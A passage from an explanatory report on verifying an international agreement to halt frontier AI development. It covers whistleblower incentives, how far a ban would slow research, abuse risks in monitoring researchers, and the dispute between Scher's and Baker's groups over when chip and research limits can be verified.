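Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising tools for detecting secret projects. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the leading models, so governments could keep in touch with many of them and pay for information. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families. Researchers who lose their work might also need support, and the draft cites the centre that employed former Soviet weapons scientists as a precedent.

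A ban could have a large effect even with imperfect detection, because most researchers and investors obey the law. Scher guesses informally that research on leading AI would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion, a fall to 10 percent would stretch the 4.2 years in the earlier table to about 42. That assumption is generous, since the people who carried on might be the most capable and would probably choose the most promising ideas. AI systems, which are easy to copy, could also replace the missing researchers. A group that relied on them would need chips but few human experts who might reveal the work.

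Monitoring researchers creates a risk of abuse. A government could easily turn several of the 28 measures, including tracking software on work computers and lie-detector tests, against critics or ordinary scientists. Lie-detector tests are also unreliable. A holder might reasonably refuse these measures while accepting inspections of its data centres.

### The disagreement over readiness

Scher and colleagues believe their agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it now, though they warn that further progress in AI could change this. Their confidence depends on governments being willing to keep inspectors at every important site, switch off chips that nobody can verify, and restrict research. Baker and colleagues consider a harder case, in which data centres keep running, companies keep their secrets, and a hostile government tries to cheat.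 They conclude that the technical layers of verification could probably be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress, but that the layers that rely on people could give some assurance sooner.

These positions differ less than they seem to. Rivals could probably check today that a known data centre is switched off, but checking what it computes without exposing its owner's secrets probably needs years of development. A payer could therefore pay soon for registering, moving or shutting down chips, and withhold payment for limits on their use until the tools for verifying those limits have passed tests that both sides accept.

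The disagreement about algorithmic progress is deeper, because better instruments in data centres won't detect a handful of chips in an office. The draft relies on research restrictions to keep its chip limits useful throughout the halt. Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify those restrictions and considers hidden data centres the hardest problem. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could indefinitely prevent a given AI capability from spreading, since chips become more plentiful and algorithms more efficient. They would use verification mainly to monitor the most advanced systems, so that countries have time to prepare defences before others can build the same capabilities with fewer chips.
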